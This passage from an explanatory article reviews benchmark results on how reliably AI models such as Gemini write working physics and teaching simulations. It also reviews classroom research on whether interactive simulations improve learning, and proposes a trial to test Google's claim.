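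Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the plans and tests, which could have favoured its own programs, but it did not rank first, and two other AI judges ranked the models in much the same order. A more serious limitation for simulations is that a screenshot can't show motion. An orbit that slowly spirals outward could match the reference picture when the script captures it.

### Interactive versions of research papers

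*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in the April launch, on 201 tasks. Each task was based on a research paper from one of five fields, none of them physics. The model had to write a complete web application with five parts, including an interactive diagram of the paper's method, a simulation and charts of the results. This is far more work than responding to a chat request for a simulation of the Moon's orbit.

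The build success rate is the share of programs that compile and start. The interaction rate measures how often a user's actions produce a change that the researchers' software can detect.

| Field | Gemini 3.1 Pro, build success | Gemini 3.1 Pro, interaction | GPT-5.4, build success | GPT-5.4, interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 90.2% | 47.8% | 97.6% | 66.3% |
| Chemistry | 78.0% | 41.9% | 100% | 50.7% |
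| Computer science | 82.2% | 27.9% | 97.8% | 49.7% |
| Economics | 87.5% | 29.1% | 100% | 47.8% |
| Human–computer interaction | 97.1% | 39.1% | 100% | 55.0% |

The build rates may not describe first attempts. The main text of the paper says models wrote each application in a single pass, but an appendix describes up to five rounds of repair for programs that failed to build. If the rates include repaired programs, the first-attempt rates were lower.

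Build failures also matter less for a chat simulation. These applications used React and TypeScript, which need a build step before a browser can run the code. A plain HTML page, like those in Google's research system, skips that step, though it can still crash.

### What the interaction rate counts

Dai and colleagues define the interaction rate in two incompatible ways. Their formula gives the share of programs in which at least one action changes the page, but elsewhere they treat the rate as the share of buttons, sliders and other elements that respond. Under the formula, Gemini's 29.1% in economics would mean that about seven programs in ten did not respond to anything the user did, whereas under the other definition many of those programs could have had some working controls.

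The published interaction rates can't come from the formula. Every build rate in economics is a multiple of 2.5%, which fits a set of 40 tasks. GPT-5.4 built all 40, so the share of its programs with at least one response would also have to be a multiple of 2.5%, but the published figure is 47.8%. That figure is almost certainly the share of elements that responded, because in one of the paper's charts the interaction rates appear above bars that compare responsive elements with all elements.

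The rate probably leaves out many working controls, even as a share of elements. The researchers' software finds the elements on a page, operates each one and watches for changes in the page's structure. A canvas is a single element in that structure, whatever the program draws on it. So if a slider only makes the program redraw the Moon on a canvas, the software detects no response. Most 3D scenes in a browser also use a canvas. The software can detect changes to a chart made with SVG, because the chart's lines and shapes are separate elements.

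Many programs also show a number beside the slider. A change in that number could reveal the response, but only if the page updates it in a way the software monitors.

Another problem is that the software moves each slider to its midpoint. Sliders often start there, in which case even one that works should change nothing.

The software can also overcount responses, because a button that only changes its own colour counts as responding. The interaction rate is therefore a rough measure of whether controls respond and doesn't show whether they work as labelled. GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini in every field is probably real, because both took the same test, but part of it could come from Gemini drawing on a canvas more often.

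An AI judge also compared screenshots from before and after each action and scored whether the changes made sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.3 out of 40 on this, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.8. Their total scores, which also included appearance, relevance, clarity and stability, were 53.8 and 79.4 out of 100.

The same researchers had earlier built an agent, PaperVoyager, which can split a task into parts, have a model write each part and then assemble them. Running on Gemini 3.1, it raised the total score from 53.8 to 65.9. Only about two of those 12 points came from better interaction, and most of the rest came from better appearance and from following the paper more closely. The interaction rate fell slightly in two fields, chemistry and human–computer interaction.

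### Whether controls do what they say

*WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 kinds of 3D scene and simulation, based on three.js examples and similar public demonstrations. An AI agent clicked, dragged and typed in each program, then compared the result with a written expectation. This method comes closer to checking whether controls work as labelled.

All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3D programs built successfully, but they fully passed only 26.7% of the interaction tests, partly passed 18.5%, and failed 54.8%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, fully passed 30.1%. A successful start is therefore a very poor guide to whether a program's controls work.

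Some of those failures may have been the agent's fault. The agent agreed with human judges 82% of the time on 100 ordinary web pages written by Gemini. The researchers did not report the same comparison for 3D scenes, where an agent may find it harder to see what has changed.

*LivePhys* (Dai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it asked general-purpose models to simulate 50 mechanics problems from textbooks and similar materials, each with a diagram. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 76% of the programs ran. The sliders controlled the right quantities in 58%, and the objects started in the right places in only 42%. That model is several generations old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

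In an alternative method that may prove more lasting, the researchers had a model describe the objects, their properties and the contacts between them, then passed that description to an existing physics engine, which calculates motion and collisions. With this method, 94% of the simulations ran, 90% had correctly connected sliders and 92% had the right layout. These results support letting a model change the details of a lesson without changing the tested calculation.

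### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

Professional engineering software often runs simulations without detecting that the physics is wrong. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song and Liu (2026) asked three language models to write inputs for MOOSE, which simulates several physical processes at once. They used 220 problems for which experts had supplied correct versions. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the inputs that ran described a different physical problem from the one requested.

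These problems are much harder than the Moon's orbit, so the percentages don't apply to the Gemini app. But the same cause applies, because a program with the wrong power of distance in its law of gravity also runs without an error message.

Song and Liu built a checker that reads the equations in a MOOSE input and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation. It caught 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics and accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics intact. The checker works because each building block in MOOSE stands for a known part of an equation. A chatbot's JavaScript has no such blocks, so a similar checker for it would be much harder to make.

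The checker also needs the correct equations to compare against. If a model supplies them based on its own interpretation of the request, any misunderstanding can carry over into the check and then into the repaired code.

*WorldSolver* (2026) describes another approach, which tests the calculated motion for violations of physical laws, such as mass disappearing or solid objects passing through each other. The models aren't told which laws the tests cover, so they can't write programs just to pass the tests. As with checking an orbit's energy, a program can pass and still break a law that the tests don't cover.

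### Short prompts and first attempts

Most people who use the Gemini app type a sentence or two, without a detailed plan. *The Single-File Test* (Cabezas Palacios, 2026) came closest to those conditions. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Cabezas Palacios sent 17 prompts to public chatbots, including Gemini 3 Pro on the Gemini website. The prompts asked for small web programs, with subjects such as a paper aeroplane and a drifting car, and half had 20 words or fewer. Only the first answer counted.

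Gemini averaged 7.97 out of 10, almost the same as GPT (7.96) and behind Claude (8.51). Its answers took an average of 46 seconds. The score combined how closely the program followed the prompt (40%), whether it worked (35%) and how it looked (25%). Gemini's score suggests that its first attempts usually ran and did much of what the prompt asked. Cabezas Palacios judged the programs from videos and didn't check them against physics, so the score doesn't measure whether the paper aeroplane flew like a real one.

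One person's marks for 17 programs are limited evidence, especially as Cabezas Palacios sometimes knew which model had written the program. The study also gives reason to be cautious about AI judges. When Gemini marked the videos for all the models, it gave an average of 8.37 for whether the programs worked, compared with the human average of 7.58. It tended to give high marks to programs that looked complete, even when they were awkward or partly wrong.

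### Finding and repairing faults

*From Prompt to Embodied Simulation* (Levy, Glazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a first prompt is "almost never perfect". The paper describes physicists' experience with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the app's Canvas mode, where the model writes a program and runs it in the same window. They simulated a light wave that a student controls by moving a thumb and finger in front of a camera.

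In early versions, the wave's values drifted when the hand moved towards or away from the camera, and the wave jumped whenever its length changed. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed each fault. Tracking a hand is harder than reading a slider, so an ordinary simulation may need fewer corrections. The researchers did not count how many attempts failed.

Another example from Levy and colleagues shows how a program can run properly but get the science wrong. The right-hand rule uses the directions of three fingers to show which way a magnetic field pushes a moving charge. Programs that use a front-facing camera often mirror the picture. That would make the student's right hand look like a left hand and teach the rule backwards, even if the arrows followed the fingers perfectly. Levy and colleagues knew this and told Gemini not to mirror the picture, but a student learning the rule for the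 first time probably wouldn't know to do that.

In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education*, Google researchers Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to write teaching simulations and checked them automatically for faults. Only 3.5% passed every check at first, but 69.3% did after ten rounds of correction.

The 3.5% is not an estimate for the chat feature. Each simulation had to have accurate readouts, a clear layout and five achievable goals of increasing difficulty. A simulation with one unreachable goal would fail these checks, but could easily have counted as error-free in Google's earlier research on generative UI.

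Teachers then reviewed the simulations that had passed, on 40 topics including gravity and orbits, and accepted 86% of them. If the 69.3% pass rate also held for those topics, about 60% of attempts, with up to ten repairs each, would produce a simulation a teacher would accept. The system makes five attempts at each request, so the chance of getting at least one usable simulation is higher. In an earlier trial, Google's reviewers found at least one simulation good enough to show the teacher for 33 of 36 requests.

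Physics and chemistry simulations received some of the best ratings. Biology simulations were rated lower, partly because topics such as the stages of cell division involve remembering a sequence more than changing quantities, and the results resembled textbook pages.

Google has not disclosed whether the Gemini app runs similar checks before it shows a simulation.

### Evidence from the Gemini feature itself

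Published trials of the April feature are mostly single demonstrations. In Roth's trial, the Moon moved and the controls worked. Particle.news' *Google Gemini Adds In-Chat 3D Models and Real-Time Simulations* summarises a similar trial and adds that users tap "Show me the visualization" after sending a prompt. These reports show that the feature can produce a program that starts and responds. They don't count failed attempts or check the orbit against the law of gravity, and journalists have little reason to publish failures.

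Google's announcement gave no success rate, and there seems to be no published list of the feature's faults. With so many people using the app, the absence of a list is more likely due to a lack of systematic testing than a lack of faults.

Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4 also appear to have no published results on the tests by Chen and colleagues, Dai and colleagues or Tsai and colleagues. Newer models write better code, so the older percentages probably understate what the app can do now. The improvement is probably easiest to see in whether programs start and respond. Newer models should also make fewer scientific mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice in a program that otherwise works smoothly.

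A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could send several hundred ordinary "show me" requests to the app, record how many programs succeed at each of the four levels, and repeat some requests to see how much the results vary. With 300 requests, an observed success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

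## Whether handling a simulation improves understanding

In its April announcement, Google promised "functional simulations that can help you better understand the topic". It offered no data on learning. For a simulation to have that effect, four things have to happen:

1. The user changes something instead of only watching.
2. The program responds as the real system would.
3. The user notices the pattern in the responses and can explain it.
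4. What the user noticed lasts, and helps with new problems.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A user who never touches a slider can't test an idea with it, and a pattern produced by a faulty program isn't worth remembering. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations that people designed for teaching. This evidence is fairly strong for those simulations as a whole and weaker for each individual step.

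### Results from simulations made by people

*Simulations for STEM Learning* (D'Angelo, Rutstein and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 59 studies of school pupils, published between 1991 and 2012. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Like the strict definition above, its definition of a simulation excluded animations.

To compare studies that used different tests, the researchers converted each result to an effect size:

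g = (average of the simulation group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The researchers also applied a small correction for studies with few students.

In 46 comparisons with other kinds of teaching, students who used simulations scored higher by an average of g = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.79). With a difference of that size, the average student in the simulation group would outscore about 73% of the comparison group. The average for science alone was 0.67. The four comparisons in mathematics averaged −0.15, but four are too few to show that simulations do harm there. On tests of scientific reasoning rather than subject knowledge, the benefit was 0.26 and could have been due to chance.

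The 46 results vary widely around the average. Chance accounts for only about a fifth of that variation, so some simulations, or ways of using them, must have worked much better than others. Science classes that used a simulation for four to six sessions gained 0.91, compared with 0.49 for a single session. Simulations built into a course gained 0.81, those that stood alone but related to the course gained 0.53, and those unrelated to it gained 0.20, though the differences between these three could be due to chance.

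Someone who asks Gemini about the Moon usually has one short session outside any course, so 0.49 is a better starting guess than 0.62, even if the program is as good as one made for a classroom.

### Changing something instead of only watching

We can't tell from D'Angelo and colleagues' average whether handling the simulation was what helped, because the comparison groups had different lessons altogether. There is some reason to expect handling to help, since people remember material better if they produced or completed it themselves, which psychologists call the "generation effect". But Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues point out in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011) that most experiments on this effect use simple tasks, such as recalling a word. A user can also drag a slider and get a new picture without having to produce an explanation of it.

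Watching a simulation can also work very well. *New tools for undergraduate education in physics*, by Keller, Perkins and colleagues, describes a university lecture on standing waves, the kind that form on a string fixed at both ends. The lecturer demonstrated them with a long piece of tubing in 2002 and with a PhET simulation in 2003. On two questions about how fast points on the string were moving, 27% and 23% of students answered correctly after the tubing, and 71% and 84% after the simulation. Other things may also have changed between the two classes, but the gaps are very large for a simulation that students only watched.

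*Instructional Uses of PhET Simulations for Learning DC Circuit Concepts*, a more recent study in Chile by Gamonal-Pérez, Dominguez and Zavala, directly compared handling a simulation with watching one. It covered eight sections of a university course, with 196 engineering students enrolled. In some sections, students used PhET's circuit simulation themselves with an activity guide. In others, the instructor projected it during a lecture, and the rest had lectures without it. All sections took a ten-question test before and after.

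The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each group achieved. A class that rises from 40% to 55%, for example, has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, a gain of 0.25. Every group's gain was below 0.3, which the researchers class as low, and the students who handled the simulation had no clear advantage over those who watched it. But only 81 students took both tests, and one of the hands-on sections had about ten students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

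How much a student learns probably depends mainly on which changes they see. A lecturer knows which changes are informative and can show them. A Gemini user can test their own ideas, which a lecture can't let every student do, but has to think of something worth testing. A user who never moves the sliders gets no more from the simulation than from an animation.

### A program that responds correctly

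The classroom studies mostly used programs made by specialists, and generated programs go wrong more often. As a rough illustration with two invented figures, suppose that four in five generated simulations are correct and that a faulty one can lower scores by 0.3. If a correct simulation improves scores by 0.49 and the faulty ones teach nothing, the average benefit is 0.8 × 0.49, or about 0.39. If the faulty ones mislead students and lower their scores, it is about 0.33. Generated simulations could therefore still help on average while leaving one student in five with a false belief and no way of knowing it.

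Correct physics isn't enough either. Real equipment always obeys the laws of physics, but students can still learn less from it than from a simulation. *When learning about the real world is better done virtually* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2005) compared the two in an introductory university physics course, where 99 students did a lab on electric circuits with PhET's simulation and 132 did it with real wires and bulbs. The simulation group then did better on questions about circuits and was faster at building a real circuit and describing how it worked.

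The simulation likely has an advantage because it shows electrons moving through the wires, which nobody can see in a real circuit. Generated programs therefore also need to show what is invisible in the real system. An orbit simulation can calculate the Moon's path correctly but leave out an arrow for the Earth's pull, which is what a student most needs to see.

The Chilean results show that students can misread even a carefully made display. Students answered a question about whether a light bulb uses up electric charge. It doesn't, because the charges keep circulating and only transfer energy to the bulb. In the sections with a simulation, the share of students who thought the filament absorbed the charge fell by 64% from its starting level, while in the sections without one it more than tripled. But the share who chose the fully correct answer fell by 27% with the simulation and rose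 by 29% without it.

Gamonal-Pérez and colleagues suggest that some students saw the moving electrons and concluded that the bulb consumed or transformed them. The numbers are small and the instructors differed, so the simulation may not have caused the drop. Their explanation is still plausible, because seeing the electrons enter and leave the bulb rules out one mistake, but their movement doesn't explain where the light comes from.

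### Noticing and explaining the pattern

Alfieri and colleagues combined 164 studies of whether students learn more by working things out for themselves. The studies covered many kinds of task besides simulations. The researchers separated discovery with help from discovery without help, in which learners had no guidance or feedback.

| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
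| Discovery without help, against explicit teaching | 580 | −0.38 |
| Discovery with help, against other teaching | 360 | +0.30 |

Students left to themselves learned less than students who were taught directly. Helpful support included feedback, worked examples, step-by-step guidance, and asking students to explain what they had found.

Research on simulations has found something similar. D'Angelo and colleagues also reviewed 50 comparisons between a simulation and the same simulation with some addition, and found that the additions raised scores by an average of 0.49. Step-by-step support raised them by 0.60 and extra graphs and other displays by 0.32, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Such additions may therefore raise scores nearly as much as the simulation itself does.

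One reason is that beginners often don't know how to experiment. To find out how launch speed affects an orbit, a student has to change only the speed. Alfieri and colleagues cite the psychologist David Klahr's argument that many learners won't discover this method by themselves, and that nothing in the materials shows them when they have failed to use it. If a student moves the speed and gravity sliders together, the program still draws a valid orbit, and the student can't tell which change produced it. Searching among many combinations also takes up attention the student needs to think about the result.

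Gemini users can read an explanation and ask questions in the same chat, so working with a simulation there is not discovery without any help. Software can also guide people effectively. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education*, which covers students from secondary school upwards, found an average effect size of 0.53 for such support, though studies with tighter controls found smaller effects.

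But the chatbot has to offer the guidance, and the user has to follow it. The teaching simulations that Kovshov and colleagues generated included goals for the student. Google's announcement of the chat feature mentions no goals, questions or feedback.

### A student closes the orbit

Suppose a student opens a Moon simulation and launches the Moon at 1.5 km/s, and it leaves the screen. The student lowers the speed a little at a time and stops at 1.22 km/s, when the path closes into a long ellipse.

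The student has learned that, at this distance and with this gravity, the Moon comes back after a launch at 1.22 km/s but not after one at 1.5 km/s. They have probably also gathered that a slower launch makes the Moon more likely to stay.

The student closed the path by trial and error, without having to think about gravity, and hasn't learned why it closed. They may well believe that 1.22 km/s is the only correct speed, when 1.1 and 1.3 km/s would also give closed paths. They don't know what happens at much lower speeds, and they couldn't say how the answer would change if the Moon started further away.

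Suppose Gemini asks the student to predict what will happen at 0.92 km/s before the next attempt. At that speed the Moon dips to about 68% of its starting distance and comes back, but many students would expect it to crash because it is too slow for a circular orbit. Those students then have to explain why their prediction failed. The explanation is the same as when gravity doubles. The Moon gains speed as it falls, here by almost half, and climbs out again.

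Without the prediction, the student might have seen only another ellipse. With it, they have found a specific mistake in their own thinking.

A second question can test whether a student can apply the explanation to a new case. If the Moon started twice as far away, would it need more or less speed for a circular orbit? It would need less, about 0.72 km/s, because the Earth's pull is weaker there. A student who understands that gravity has to bend the path into a circle has a good chance of working this out, but one who has only found a setting that works has no way to do so.

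The evidence for asking people to predict first is indirect. Alfieri and colleagues found that asking learners for explanations helps, and a wrong prediction gives a learner something to explain. Predicting might not help, for instance, if a student guesses at random to get past the question. A user can easily try it by adding a line to the prompt, such as "ask me to predict each result before I move the slider, then ask me why it happened".

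### Whether the knowledge lasts and carries over

Few of the classroom studies checked whether students remembered what they had learned. D'Angelo and colleagues counted 76 tests in the 59 studies they reviewed, and only five were given more than two weeks after the last lesson. The 0.62 therefore mostly measures what students could do soon after the lessons. The researchers who ran the studies also designed 58 of the tests. Such tests can favour the simulation group because they tend to cover exactly what the simulation shows.

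The circuits experiment is among the better evidence on both points. The final exam included three questions about circuits, and students took it two months after the laboratory class, according to SERC's *Using PhET simulations to replace real equipment in lab*, a page for university teachers. Keller and colleagues report average scores of 59.3% for students who had used the simulation and 47.6% for those who had used real equipment. The circuit-building task also tested whether what students learned on a screen carried over to real wires.

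This result warrants caution because PhET's own team ran the experiment, whole laboratory sections used one method or the other, and there were only three exam questions. The students also used the simulation in a timetabled class with set work. The result shows that a simulation can have a lasting effect under those conditions, which are very different from using one alone with a chatbot.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested how much students retain after learning with an ordinary AI tool. In a supervised experiment, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. They took one test immediately afterward and another a week later, both without AI. Access to AI raised scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a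 tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them.

The experiment didn't involve simulations, but a similar difference could easily arise with them. The screen looks the same whether a student uses the Moon program to check their own reasoning or asks Gemini which speed gives a circular orbit, types it in and moves on.

### Trials of lessons made with AI

Google has tested Learn Your Way, one of its generated lesson formats, on students. The experimental system uses a Gemini model to rewrite a textbook chapter for a student's school grade and interests, and adds narrated slides, an audio lesson, diagrams that organise the main ideas, and quizzes. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), Google's LearnLM Team randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area to study a chapter on adolescent brain development with either Learn Your Way or a PDF reader.

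The students studied for 20 to 40 minutes and took a test immediately afterward. Three days later they received a shorter test by email, which 58 of them completed. The Learn Your Way group scored higher on both tests (p = 0.03 for each). If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 30 students in each group, that p-value corresponds very roughly to an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, though the data fit anything from about 0.1 to 1.1.

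This is a randomised trial with a delayed test, which is more than most products of this kind have. It provides little evidence about simulations, because Learn Your Way doesn't include any with parameters that students can change. Its closest equivalents are timelines that students order by dragging boxes, and diagrams they can expand.

The quizzes may explain much of the result. Every student in the Learn Your Way group used them, while the PDF group had none, and it is well established that answering questions helps people remember what they've studied. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), university students in data science courses who practised on questions written by a language model got 89% of quiz answers right, against 73% for those who didn't. The LearnLM Team acknowledge that their trial can't show which parts of the system helped.

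Google also had a stake in the outcome. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), a companion paper, discloses in its conflict-of-interest statement that Google funded the study and took part in its design, its analysis and the decision to publish. An independent replication would be very valuable, though Google's involvement isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

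More interaction doesn't guarantee more learning. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) reports an experiment in which 20 university students learned about two topics, using a search tool and a language model, and wrote essays. The students interacted with the language model in richer ways, but the two experts who marked the essays gave no higher grades to the work done with it. A group of 20 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The experiment is still a useful warning, because people who argue for interactive answers often treat the interaction itself as the benefit.

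A search of research papers found no trial that measured learning from simulations a chatbot had written, whether in Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT.

OpenAI makes a similar claim to Google's about its own prepared modules, with a little more support. Its announcement links to research suggesting that interactive visual lessons can give many students a stronger grasp of concepts than traditional teaching. It also says that students in early testing found the modules helped them understand how variables relate, and that parents and teachers liked them. The research is relevant but didn't test OpenAI's modules, and the comments describe how people felt about using them. OpenAI says it plans to publish findings on how AI affects learning over time.

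### Feeling that one understands

People can feel that they understand something and still do badly on a test of it. The Learn Your Way trial measured both students' sense of understanding and their test scores. Afterwards, 97% of the students who had used the system agreed that it had helped them gain a good understanding of the chapter, and 87% of the students with the PDF said the same of the PDF. In groups of 30, that is 29 students against 26. The PDF group scored lower on both tests.

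Enjoyment differed far more than learning did. Ninety percent of the system's users said they enjoyed it, compared with 57% for the PDF reader. A company that relied on an enjoyment survey would probably overestimate how much more its users had learned.

Students don't always misjudge their learning in the same direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial that measured both actual and perceived learning, found that medical students felt they learned more in interactive sessions than in lectures. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which undergraduates felt they had learned less from active classes. It suggests that medical students may be better at judging their own learning because they have spent more years studying. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students'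 negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

Students using a simulation could overestimate or underestimate how much they have learned. Moving a slider and seeing the orbit respond instantly may make a student feel they understand more than they do. Predicting wrongly several times in a row may feel like failure, even if the student is learning more. Praise from early users and raters' preference for generated pages therefore can't replace a test of what students have learned.

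### A trial of Gemini's simulations

A trial could test Google's claim by assigning students at random to four groups, all studying the same topic for the same length of time:

| Group | What the students get |
| --- | --- |
| Text | A Gemini answer with fixed diagrams |
| Video | The same answer, with a recording of someone operating a simulation |
| Simulation | The same answer, with a simulation that Gemini writes for that student |
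| Simulation with prompts | The same, but Gemini asks for predictions and explanations |

Comparing the video and simulation groups would show whether handling the program adds anything to watching it. Comparing the two simulation groups would show what the prompts add. A fifth group with a PhET simulation would help show how much students lose when a program is generated instead of made and tested by specialists.

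Each student should get a newly generated program, as they would at home. If the researchers picked one good simulation for the whole group, they would be testing that simulation and not the feature. They should keep everyone's results, including those of students whose program failed. An expert should check every program afterwards so the researchers can see whether students with faulty ones learned the errors.

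The students should take one test before the lesson, another straight after it and a third at least a month later, all without AI. The third test should include problems that the simulation didn't show, such as the question about a Moon that starts twice as far away. Students should estimate their own score before each test, which would show whether simulations make people overconfident.

The trial would have to be much larger than Learn Your Way's. For a good (80%) chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

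16/d²

students. An effect of 0.3, the average benefit that Alfieri and colleagues found for discovery with help, requires about 180 students in each group, or a little over 700 for the four. Groups of 30 would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.7 or more.

The results would support Google's claim if the simulation group beat the text group on the new problems a month later. If only the group with prompts did so, the simulations would still be worth having, but Google would need to build the questions into the feature because most people won't think to ask for them.
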